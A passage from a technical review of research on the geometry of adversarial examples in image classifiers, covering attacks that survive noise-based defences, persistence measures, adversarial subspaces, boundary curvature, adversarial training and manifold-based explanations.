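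The attacker's shifts have an RMS length of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. The defender's random points are typically closer to the input, at 0.17 on MNIST and 2.9 levels on CIFAR-10. An example that is still misclassified after each shift is therefore likely to be misclassified at most of the defender's points, even though the attacker checks 20 points and the defender checks 100.

On 100 test images per dataset, networks without adversarial training had the following accuracy:

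| Input | MNIST, single prediction | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single prediction | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| FGSM | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Low-confidence C&W | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

Adversarial training helped little. When He and colleagues combined it with the vote, accuracy on OptMargin examples was 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. In a smaller test on ImageNet, the vote correctly classified 66% of natural images, 64% of low-confidence examples and 16% of OptMargin examples.

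The margin required a fairly small additional change. On MNIST, the average RMS change rose from 0.073 for low-confidence examples to 0.158. A change of that size is visible, but the original digit remains clear. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.82 to 1.13 levels. C&W with κ set to 40 instead required changes of 0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 levels on CIFAR-10.

High-dimensional geometry explains why the margin requires only slightly larger changes on CIFAR-10. A random shift of 8 levels moves an input towards or away from a flat boundary by only about 8/55, or 0.14 levels. To remain adversarial under all 19 such shifts, an example would have to lie about 0.27 levels past the boundary, and OptMargin's changes were 0.31 levels larger. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 0.02, but the increase was 0.085. The MNIST boundary must therefore bend much more over the length of these shifts.

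### Recognising an example by its surroundings

OptMargin examples still had different surroundings from natural images. He and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell the two apart, using the sorted list of boundary distances and three numbers that describe how few classes border on the input. For the MNIST network without adversarial training, this classifier wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. Their headline accuracy of 90.4% is for natural images, on which the classifier did worse. The best result for CIFAR-10 was 96.4%, on an adversarially trained network.

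This detector needs training examples from the attack it is meant to detect. When He and colleagues trained it only on low-confidence examples, it missed 74% of OptMargin examples on MNIST and 57% on CIFAR-10 (both for networks without adversarial training). FGSM examples were also harder to recognise. A detector trained on them still missed 33% on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 20% of natural images. Collecting the distances is also slow on the largest network, at about 70 seconds per natural image.

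He et al. left open whether an attack could imitate the surroundings of a natural image. OptMargin wasn't designed to do that, so the 90.4% figure doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### Persistence: how much noise a label survives

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, turned stability under noise into a single number for each input. They call an input x (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of its noisy copies get the same label as x:

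P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ, where x′ is drawn from N(x, σ²I).

Here C is the classifier, and N(x, σ²I) means x plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every value. The γ-persistence of x is the largest noise level σ at which x remains stable. Bell and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.7, so persistence is the noise level at which the share of noisy copies that keep x's label first falls to 70%. For a point at distance d past a flat boundary, that share is Φ(d/σ), which equals 0.7 when d/σ is about 0.52, so the persistence would be about 1.9d.

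They estimate persistence by bisection:

1. Find one noise level at which x is stable and a higher one at which it isn't, starting from 0.5 and 1.5 and halving or doubling them as necessary.
2. Classify a batch of noisy copies at the midpoint.
3. If more than 70% keep the label, make the midpoint the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat until the share is close enough to 70% or the steps run out.

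For example, if 55% of copies keep the label at the first midpoint of 1.0, the next test is at 0.75. The method assumes that this share falls steadily as noise increases. If it dips below 70% and recovers, bisection may miss the dip and return too high a value.

On MNIST, the average persistence for eight convolutional networks with 4 to 512 channels per layer was between 0.35 and 0.83 for natural images and between 0.03 and 0.10 for adversarial images. The gap was much smaller for two smaller fully connected networks, with averages of 0.65 for natural images and 0.56 for adversarial images in one, and 0.73 and 0.56 in the other. On ImageNet pictures of goldfinches, two older networks also had lower average persistence for adversarial images than for natural ones, at 0.0049 compared with 0.0155 for AlexNet and 0.0011 compared with 0.0146 for VGG16.

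Three single-layer MNIST networks gave the opposite result. In the one whose training penalised large weights most, adversarial images had an average persistence of 12.2, compared with 1.9 for natural images. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling these networks took such large changes that the altered images were more stable than natural ones. Single-layer networks have nearly flat boundaries, and an image that stopped at one would have a persistence near zero, so the attack must have moved the images well past the boundary.

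Low persistence may only mean that the attack stopped early, so it is not by itself evidence of an unusually shaped boundary. Comparing points on both sides of the boundary is more informative.

### Crossing the boundary on the way to an adversarial image

Bell and colleagues measured persistence along the straight line from a natural image to an adversarial one. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and then recover at the same rate on the other side. On a line from a goldfinch to an adversarial image that VGG16 labels "indigo bunting", persistence dropped sharply at the boundary and was much lower on the adversarial side than on the goldfinch side, which suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial image. A second line, towards an image labelled "alligator lizard", also showed the main change at the crossing, but the values there depended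 more on the choice of γ.

In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) drew similar lines on MNIST from a natural 4 to a natural 6 and to an adversarial 6. For points along each line, Bell plotted the share of noisy copies that keep the label at each noise level. Persistence dropped on the way to adversarial images, and Bell conjectures that these images arise at sharp corners of the decision regions. The plots cover individual examples, so they show that such corners can occur but not how common they are. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured more curvature where the boundary separates an image from an adversarial example than where it separates two test images.

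Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which the lines cross the boundary. They located each crossing by bisection, took 5,000 points extremely close to it, and ran an attack from each point to find a nearby boundary point. They estimated the perpendicular to the boundary as the direction in which these boundary points varied least.

Lines between two test images and lines to adversarial images both crossed the decision boundary obliquely, but the adversarial lines tended to be closer to perpendicular. Bell's dissertation has a different emphasis, reporting shallow angles "especially" for adversarial images, based on the pair of digits described above.

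In MNIST's 784 dimensions, a random line typically meets even a flat boundary at an angle of only one or two degrees. A good attack should cross more steeply than a line between two arbitrary images, because the shortest path to a smooth boundary is perpendicular to it. The measured angles largely fit this geometry, which is a simpler explanation than Bell and colleagues' suggestion that oblique boundaries may make networks vulnerable.

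### Defences that add noise

If adversarial examples are less stable than natural images, a defender can add noise to an input and check whether the network's answer changes. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies this idea to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. The detector adds Gaussian noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the network's output. It flags the image if that median exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images. Across three networks and four attacks, with a noise level of 0.03, it caught an average of 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

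The experiment suited the detector in two ways. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so their examples lay close to the boundary, where noise has the most effect. Each task also had only two classes, such as healthy and diseased, so any noisy copy that left the wrong class returned to the right one. With more classes, noise may reveal an attack without recovering the correct label. Bell and colleagues found that noisy copies of adversarial images were often assigned to neither the original class nor the attacker's target.

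*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a detector that tests stability without adding noise. It covers one part of the image after another and flags the image if the model's answers become too uncertain.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that it is difficult to create an attack that resists noise, but they did not test one. OptMargin, introduced eight years earlier, was such an attack against defences that use voting. An attacker who knows the defence can include noisy copies of the input in the objective and search until the network misclassifies all of them too. Against a detector that compares outputs instead of labels, the attacker can penalize any change in the output under noise.

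The flat-boundary formula shows how little this may require. With noise of 0.03 per value, an example that lies 0.06 past the boundary keeps its wrong label in 98% of noisy copies. For an image with 150,000 values, the noise has an L2 length of about 11.6, nearly 200 times as much as the extra depth. A curved boundary raises the cost, as it did for OptMargin on MNIST, and the budget may then become too small. (Surviving 20 shifts, or any number of random samples, is also not a proof. Certifying an attack against randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over Gaussian noise, requires a bound on the whole noise distribution.)

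The standard attack on a randomised defence is expectation over transformation (EOT). *DIGN* (2026), which proposes another noise-based defence, describes EOT as estimating the expected gradient under random transformations. In practice, the attacker averages gradients over many noise draws, so the search tends to find changes that work for most draws.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, analysed how the shape of an adversarial region affects how well noise defends against it. For a fixed volume of adversarial inputs, noise works best if they form thin filaments, because almost any random step leaves a filament. It works worst if they form a ball around the attacker's chosen point. OptMargin in effect searches for places where the region is wide enough to resemble such a ball.

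In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adding noise during training and use raised a standard network's accuracy under an ordinary L-infinity attack from 0.2% to 25.5%, but EOT, which takes the noise into account, reduced this to 12.0%. They also added noise and an edge-preserving smoothing filter to an adversarially trained network. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.6% to 68.6%, but accuracy was only 63.7% under the EOT version, so about 70% of the apparent gain disappeared. With more passes of the filter, accuracy was 69.6% under AutoAttack and 67.2% under the EOT version, so most of the gain remained.

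## Are adversarial examples isolated points or parts of large regions?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare but densely spread pockets. This would explain how a network can label almost every new image correctly and still make errors on images very close to those. They offered this only as a conjecture and said they did not know how often such errors occur.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if a network is roughly linear, a change fools it whenever the change is long enough and points at least partly along the gradient of the loss. Errors would then fill the whole region beyond a boundary. When they moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the line that FGSM defines, the logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over wide stretches of the line. They also pointed to transfer, because errors at scattered, very precise points should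 not recur in separately trained models. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example made for the deep network, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time.

A line has only one dimension, though, so a long stretch of errors on it could belong to a region that is thin in every other direction. A stronger test is to count how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an image across a nearby boundary. Each direction could still lead to a separate patch, so the test also has to include points between the directions.

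### How many directions a flat boundary allows

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first counts of perpendicular directions that lead to adversarial examples, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their method starts from a single gradient. A direction at an angle of less than 90° to the gradient still raises the loss, but by less per unit of length. The share of the gradient's effect that a direction keeps is the cosine of the angle between them. Their lemma states that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions, rounded down, can each keep a share of at least α, and that their number can't exceed the number of input values.

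The proof is short. Let g be the gradient and take k perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, the squares of g's components along them add up to at most ‖g‖². Each component is at least α‖g‖, so

k · α²‖g‖² ≤ ‖g‖², which gives k ≤ 1/α².

We can reach this limit by rotating a set of k perpendicular axes until g makes the same angle with all of them. The component of g along each axis is then ‖g‖/√k, which is at least α‖g‖ when k is at most 1/α².

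Now suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance d and that the attack has a budget of ε, the length of the change it may make. A direction that keeps a share α of the gradient's effect moves the image αε closer to the boundary, so it reaches the boundary if α is at least d/ε. The number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary is therefore (ε/d)², rounded down. If the budget is twice the distance, each direction must keep half of the gradient's effect, and there are 4 of them, each at 60 degrees to the gradient. If the budget is five times the distance, there are 25, each at about 78 degrees. Using all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would require a budget about 55 times the distance.

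The paper applies the lemma to the loss. If an error requires the loss to rise by γ, then α = γ/(ε‖∇L‖). The paper prints this fraction upside down and also reverses how the number of directions changes, which in fact shrinks with γ and grows with ε. The lemma and its proof are correct. Nobody knows γ in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the set of directions with the most errors.

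### A space that two networks share

The experiments applied the method to two fully connected MNIST networks of different depths and two convolutional ones. In each pair, the directions were built for one network and tested on the other, with changes of L2 length 5.

| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the first network (average) | 44.28 | 15.18 |
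| Those that also fool the second network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fool the second network | 89% | 63% |

The paper's statement that adversarial examples span a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions comes from the first column. The random points are the most important evidence in the dispute over whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because they lie between the directions and nearly all of them are misclassified too.

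The figure of 25 depends on the budget. On a similar network, the boundary was on average 1.64 away in the direction of an attack, and a flat boundary at that distance would allow nine directions within a budget of 5. The higher average of 44 may come largely from a few very vulnerable images, since the count rises with the square of ε/d, the budget divided by the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary 0.35 away would allow about 200 directions, and Tramèr and colleagues found more than 200 for the most vulnerable images.

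The 99% result fits a flat boundary only if the random combinations used mostly positive multiples of the directions. When a change to an image crosses a flat boundary, the opposite change does not, so at most half of the combinations would cross it if negative multiples were as likely as positive ones. An adversarial subspace is therefore a set of directions to search in, and parts of it may contain no errors.

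Two other search methods found far fewer directions on fully connected MNIST networks. One maximised a quadratic approximation of the loss, then searched again at right angles to the first solution. It found only one direction, because the best remaining change did not fool the network. The other method searched only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear, and found 2.58 directions on average. A flat boundary explains why the first method failed, since every direction perpendicular to the steepest one runs parallel to such a boundary. The lemma's construction avoids this by using directions that all have an equal component along the gradient.

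Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in the counts. After building the perpendicular directions, Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two of the resulting changes were exactly perpendicular. The random directions that He and colleagues followed on MNIST had the same problem. The clipped changes may still span as many dimensions as before, but the lemma no longer applies to them.

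A similar count on malware detection avoids this difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues used DREBIN, a dataset of harmless and malicious programs, and described each program by 1,000 yes-or-no features. They sorted the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. Because the groups share no features, the resulting changes are perpendicular to each other. For 89% of inputs, at least one group fooled the network. On average, 42 groups did, and 22 of these also fooled a second network.

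### How close the boundaries of different models are

If two models share errors over many dimensions, their boundaries should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured this by moving from an MNIST test image in a fixed direction and recording the distance to each model's boundary. The gap between the boundaries is the difference between the two distances. They moved towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random input that the model puts in another class.

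For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary, in all three directions. For example, in the direction of an image of another class, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 from the starting image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. For two neural networks in the adversarial direction, the distance was 1.64 and the gap was 0.32. A change slightly larger than the one needed to fool one network would therefore usually fool the other. The gaps were much larger, however, when the adversarial directions came from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

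Different models often misclassify the same adversarial examples, but not always. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A quadratic model can use this pattern, but a linear model can't. Both models were still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. A large adversarial region around an image can therefore be specific to one model.

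### Fifty directions on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues searched for directions one at a time, with the pixel limits built into the search. To find each new change δ to an image x, they minimised

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. The first term falls as the answer becomes more wrong, and the second falls as the change becomes shorter. A binary search sets the weight κ. The altered image had to be misclassified and have valid pixel values, and δ had to be perpendicular to every change already found. The first change therefore points to the nearest boundary that the optimiser can find, and each later one to the nearest boundary in the directions that remain.

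The experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two networks, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training. The search found 50 directions for every image before it was stopped because of the computation required. The table shows how many of the 100 images the ResNet-50 misclassifies after they are moved a given L2 distance along the first or the tenth direction. The counts are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

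| Length of move | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the standard network, a move of 0.5 was enough to reach an adversarial example in all of the first ten directions for every image. A move of that size changes each image value by a little over two brightness levels on average. The distances grew most over the first few dimensions and kept growing slowly after the tenth. Even the fiftieth change to an image was hard to see on the standard network, while on the adversarially trained network the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth.

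A linear classifier could not produce this result. With one flat boundary, an exact search would find only one direction, for the same reason that the quadratic method failed on MNIST. With ten classes, the image's class has boundaries with nine others, so the search would find at most nine directions. An inexact search, or one that runs into the pixel limits, might leave a little of the gradient's effect for later directions, but the distances would then rise steeply. The boundaries of these networks must therefore bend so that they stay close to the image in dozens of directions. The result supports Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction of large regions, but their linear explanation doesn't fully account for it.

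### What lies between the directions

To test the space between the axes, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions in each subspace and used a binary search to find the boundary along each one. They then divided the longest of these distances by the longest distance along an axis. A high ratio means that the boundary is much farther away somewhere between the axes than along any of them. Most ratios were low, though a minority were high, and the distribution of distances shifted smoothly as the researchers added dimensions. If each of the 50 directions led to a separate region, high ratios should be common.

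However, the sample may leave out up to 60% of the directions on the standard network and up to 40% on the adversarially trained one, because Paiton and colleagues reported a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. The boundary may still be close in some of the missing directions, since even a short move is invalid if it pushes one black or white pixel out of range. But long moves are more likely to leave the valid range, so the reported distances are probably too short on average. Enough directions may also be missing to hide a one-sided region, in which about half of the directions lead away from the boundary.

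The MNIST results are weaker evidence for large regions. For more than 95% of 500 test images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the standard network, 90% of the sampled directions met the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. Most digits consist of pure black and white, so they already lie at the edge of that range. Paiton and colleagues observed that most of the MNIST adversarial examples occupy thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid range. Five networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results.

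The search is also greedy, so it never revises an earlier direction to improve a later one. Another set of 50 directions might have reached the boundary at shorter distances overall. The measured distances along the axes are therefore upper limits, which strengthens the finding that the boundary is close to the image.

### How the boundary bends

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along its surface. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the large majority of these curvatures are close to zero near natural images, so the boundary is almost flat in most directions. It is clearly curved in the remaining directions, many of which are the same from one image to the next.

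*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the boundary of a ReLU network has zero curvature inside each of its flat pieces and undefined curvature at their edges. Measurements on such networks therefore describe the average bend over some distance or over many points. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks with a smooth function instead of the ReLU. They then calculated the curvature at boundary points from ten directions for each of 50 images. When applied to a sphere of radius r, their formula gave almost exactly the correct value of 1/r for every principal curvature.

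Paiton and colleagues report that two earlier formulas failed this test. The errors they list for a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues are exactly 1/(nr), which is what one extra zero among n otherwise correct curvatures would cause. This error hardly matters in thousands of dimensions. The errors of the other formula, from a 2019 dissertation by Moosavi-Dezfooli, were often orders of magnitude larger, although Paiton and colleagues say it may have worked in the cases it was made for.

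Curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as a bowl does around a point inside it, and negative where it bends away. At the boundary point nearest to the image, positive curvature can't be tighter than that of a sphere centred on the image and passing through that point, or another part of the boundary would be nearer. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every point they measured, and the average tended to be negative on standard networks. The boundary was also much more curved within the subspaces their attack had found than within random subspaces. This result and the earlier finding that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions are both consistent with a boundary that curves strongly in only a few.

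### What adversarial training changes

Early measurements suggested that adversarial training barely moves the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of a standard MNIST network and an adversarially trained one were 0.63 apart in the adversarial direction, compared with 0.32 for two standard networks. Since the standard network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the input, a change of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would fool the defended network on average. That is less than half of the budget of 5.

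A likely reason is that much adversarial training at the time relied on one-step attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can do well in such training without becoming robust. The network's loss can curve so sharply near the training images that the one-step attack fails, which is a form of gradient masking. On an ImageNet network trained this way, one-step and multi-step attacks produced almost unrelated changes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 on a standard network. Adversarial examples made for other models still fooled the network.

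Later training moved the boundary much more. In the table above, a move of 0.5 along the first direction fools the standard ResNet-50 on all 100 images and the adversarially trained one on 28. Along the tenth direction, the same move fools the adversarially trained model on only 4. Adversarial training thus reduces both the number of vulnerable images and the number of directions in which each is vulnerable.

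Adversarial training also flattens the boundary. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) fine-tuned trained networks on DeepFool examples, which separates the effect of those examples from other effects of training from scratch. The boundary moved away from the images and became less curved. Paiton and colleagues found the same difference between their standard and adversarially trained networks, and it was larger in the subspaces their attack had found than in random ones. In those subspaces, the distance to the boundary also varied less across directions for the adversarially trained network.

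Flatter decision boundaries may themselves make networks more robust. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, reports that penalising curvature during ordinary training makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does, and therefore treats flatter boundaries as a general property of more robust models. A flat boundary close to the image is still easy to cross, so flatness can help only if the boundary is also far enough away.

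Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes lie nearby. The wrong labels in the 50 directions became more varied for eight of the ten classes on the ResNet-50, but for only six on the WideResNet, so the effect may depend on the network.

### How much boundary there is near an image

Another way to tell pockets from large regions is to measure the size of the boundary itself. Many small patches have far more surface than one large region of the same total volume, just as crushed ice has more surface than a single block. Burfitt and colleagues estimate this size, which they call the boundary volume, with a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a thin layer containing all points within ε of the boundary, it reduces to

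volume of the layer ≈ 2ε × boundary volume.

Curvature affects only the terms with higher powers of ε, so it matters little when the layer is thin enough.

To measure the layer, they draw 100,000 random points from a region of the input space and run FGSM from each with a tiny budget ε. If the label changes, the point counts as lying within ε of the boundary. The regions are small boxes around training images, or boxes around boundary points found by repeatedly halving the line between two images of different classes.

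FGSM measures distance in L-infinity, while Weyl's formula requires L2. Burfitt and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two distances is nearly constant for random flat boundaries in high dimensions. They give the constant as about 0.80, but this leaves out a factor of √n, so the L2 distance is about 44 times the L-infinity distance for CIFAR-10. This omission doesn't affect their comparisons between networks, which only require the ratio to be constant.

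On convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the boundary volume near training images was smallest at or just before the settings that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks did not show this pattern consistently. On MNIST, the layer grew faster than linearly with ε, which Burfitt and colleagues attribute to curvature.

These results compare networks with one another and don't show how much surface a network with pockets would have. The method is also poorly suited to finding pockets. It gives only a lower limit on the surface, because FGSM can miss parts of the boundary, especially small patches. With an ε of 0.003, a single step on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of up to 0.17, so it can step over a thin patch. Gradients can also vanish far from the boundary in networks that have trained for a long time, and FGSM then finds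 nothing.

### What remains of the pocket hypothesis

Because logits are continuous, adversarial examples can't be scattered among correctly classified points the way rational numbers are scattered among irrational ones. Near CIFAR-10 images, the evidence is also strongly against adversarial examples lying mainly in small, separate patches. The boundary is close in at least 50 perpendicular directions, its distance changes gradually from one direction to the next, and most of the sampled points between those directions fit the same pattern. There is much less direct evidence for larger images.

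Small patches could still exist alongside the large regions. An attack that looks for the nearest boundary will usually end at a large region if one is nearby, so it reveals little about smaller ones. A sample of 100 random directions is more likely than not to miss a given patch or gap that covers less than 0.7% of all directions. The claim that adversarial examples have extremely low probability could also still be true, since random sampling can rarely hit even large regions.

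Fifty dimensions are 1.6% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The number 50 counts perpendicular directions in which the adversarial region comes close to the image, and it is a lower limit set by the computation required. The region itself has all 3,072 dimensions, because every strict error is surrounded by a ball of errors. Random noise mostly misses the 50 directions, because only about 13% of the length of a random change typically falls within a given 50-dimensional subspace. A random change therefore has to be about eight times as long as a change lying entirely within the subspace to move the image equally far within it.

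A much larger number comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied all inputs to which a network gives one class with a probability above 90%, whether or not these resemble a natural image. To sample them, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability was high enough. They then measured how evenly the samples vary in different directions with the participation ratio,

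(λ₁ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_n²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of n perpendicular axes. The ratio is n if all the variances are equal, and 1 if the samples vary along only one axis. It was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. On ImageNet it was over 130,000 out of 150,528.

Much of this may come from the starting points, because random noise has a participation ratio of about 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and samples that move only a short way from the noise will keep nearly all of it. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave a lower limit of 500. The experiment shows that inputs a network confidently assigns to a class exist almost everywhere in the space, but it doesn't measure how much of the space around a particular photograph they fill.

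## Why does the boundary pass so close to natural images?

A network can label nearly every new photograph correctly and still have a boundary very close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this a paradox because the classes seem both to be well separated and to touch everywhere. Most explanations start from the data manifold, a low-dimensional set that researchers assume natural images lie on or near. A network learns only from points on or near this set, so its boundary can separate the classes well there and lie almost anywhere outside it. An on-manifold change, such as shortening the tail of a handwritten digit, turns an image into another plausible one. An off-manifold change, such as adding faint noise to a plain background, moves the image away from natural images.

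Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured how few directions account for most of the variance in a dataset. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% and 153 account for 95%. The rival explanations differ mainly about what the boundary does in the remaining directions.

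### Room outside the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. To resist every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Even if the manifold has only 20 dimensions, the tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. A classifier can therefore be right on the whole manifold while its boundary still cuts through the tube, and a higher codimension gives the boundary more directions in which to do so.

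How close the boundary comes also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an ideal boundary as the set of points whose nearest neighbours on the manifold belong to two or more classes. If the two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3 in about 3,000 dimensions, the ideal boundary for L2 is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. By their formula, the ideal boundary for L-infinity comes within an L2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. A classifier can therefore be as robust as possible in one norm and fragile in another.

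Codimension allows adversarial examples but doesn't explain why a boundary would come close to the data. Tanay and Griffin had already built a counterexample from images of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Each class has a codimension of 5,000, but a linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. Reaching its boundary therefore means turning the whole right half grey, which is an L2 change of about 35, and a person would also place the result halfway between the classes.

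They made a similar objection to the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes add up in high dimensions. The original score is a sum over the same number of values, so it can grow too. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling them on 99% of test images took a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases. (Enlarging an image adds pixels but little new information, so a dataset with truly finer detail might behave differently.)

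### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. They compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary runs halfway between the average images of the two classes. They call the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors the deviation angle. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which natural images hardly vary has almost no effect on accuracy, but it can bring the boundary much closer to every image.

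Suppose two classes are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and images vary in the second direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The nearest-centroid boundary, x₁ = 0, is 1 away from each centre. Tilting it to x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 changes few labels, because the second term typically shifts an image's score by only about 0.1, compared with a lead of 1 at the centre. But the tilt reduces the distance from each centre to the boundary to 1/√101, or about 0.1. This is the original distance multiplied by the cosine of the deviation angle, which is 84 degrees. The shortest path from a centre to the boundary now runs almost entirely along the second direction and ends about ten of that direction's standard deviations from the centre.

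The best evidence comes from linear classifiers trained with different penalties on large weights. With a strong penalty, they approached the nearest-centroid classifier, and only clearly visible changes to an image fooled them. When the penalty was weak, their boundaries tilted to overfit the training data, and much smaller changes could fool them.

The mathematical analysis covers only flat boundaries. A single tilted plane gives one short perpendicular route out of a class, but Paiton and colleagues found at least 50 from CIFAR-10 images. A deep network's boundary would therefore have to tilt differently in different places. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. This would explain why adversarially trained networks have adversarial examples that stay closer to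 the data manifold.

### How training could leave the boundary close

One possible cause of the tilt is that the classes overlap along the manifold. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) points out that a good classifier then has to rely on off-manifold directions, where training is slow. With a squared-error loss, for example, the speed at which gradient descent learns along a direction is proportional to the data's variance in that direction. If the standard deviation in one direction is a hundredth of that in another, learning along it takes 10,000 times as long. When training stops, the boundary may separate the classes but still be closer to them than it has to be.

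In a later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), Haldar and colleagues found that longer training and second-order optimisation each made networks considerably more robust, even without adversarial training. Second-order optimisation uses the curvature of the loss to speed up training along slow directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network, suppressed the gain. Haldar and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to unfinished training, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed it to fitting the training data too closely. Both explanations may be right, since Tanay and Griffin's result comes from linear classifiers and the later one from neural networks.

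Melamed and colleagues proved that the boundary can end up close to the data even if the off-manifold directions carry no information at all. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and computes

N(x) = u₁ max(w₁·x, 0) + … + u_m max(w_m·x, 0),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ. All training inputs lie on a flat subspace through the origin, which leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused.

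The key step is short. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every update lies inside the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the data never changes from its random starting value. At any point of the subspace where k of the m units are active, these leftover weights give the output a gradient perpendicular to the data of length at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

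with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Suppose that CIFAR-10 lay exactly in its 216 main directions and that half the units were active. The gradient would then have a length of at least 0.48, so an output of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of about 2.1 if the network stayed linear that far.

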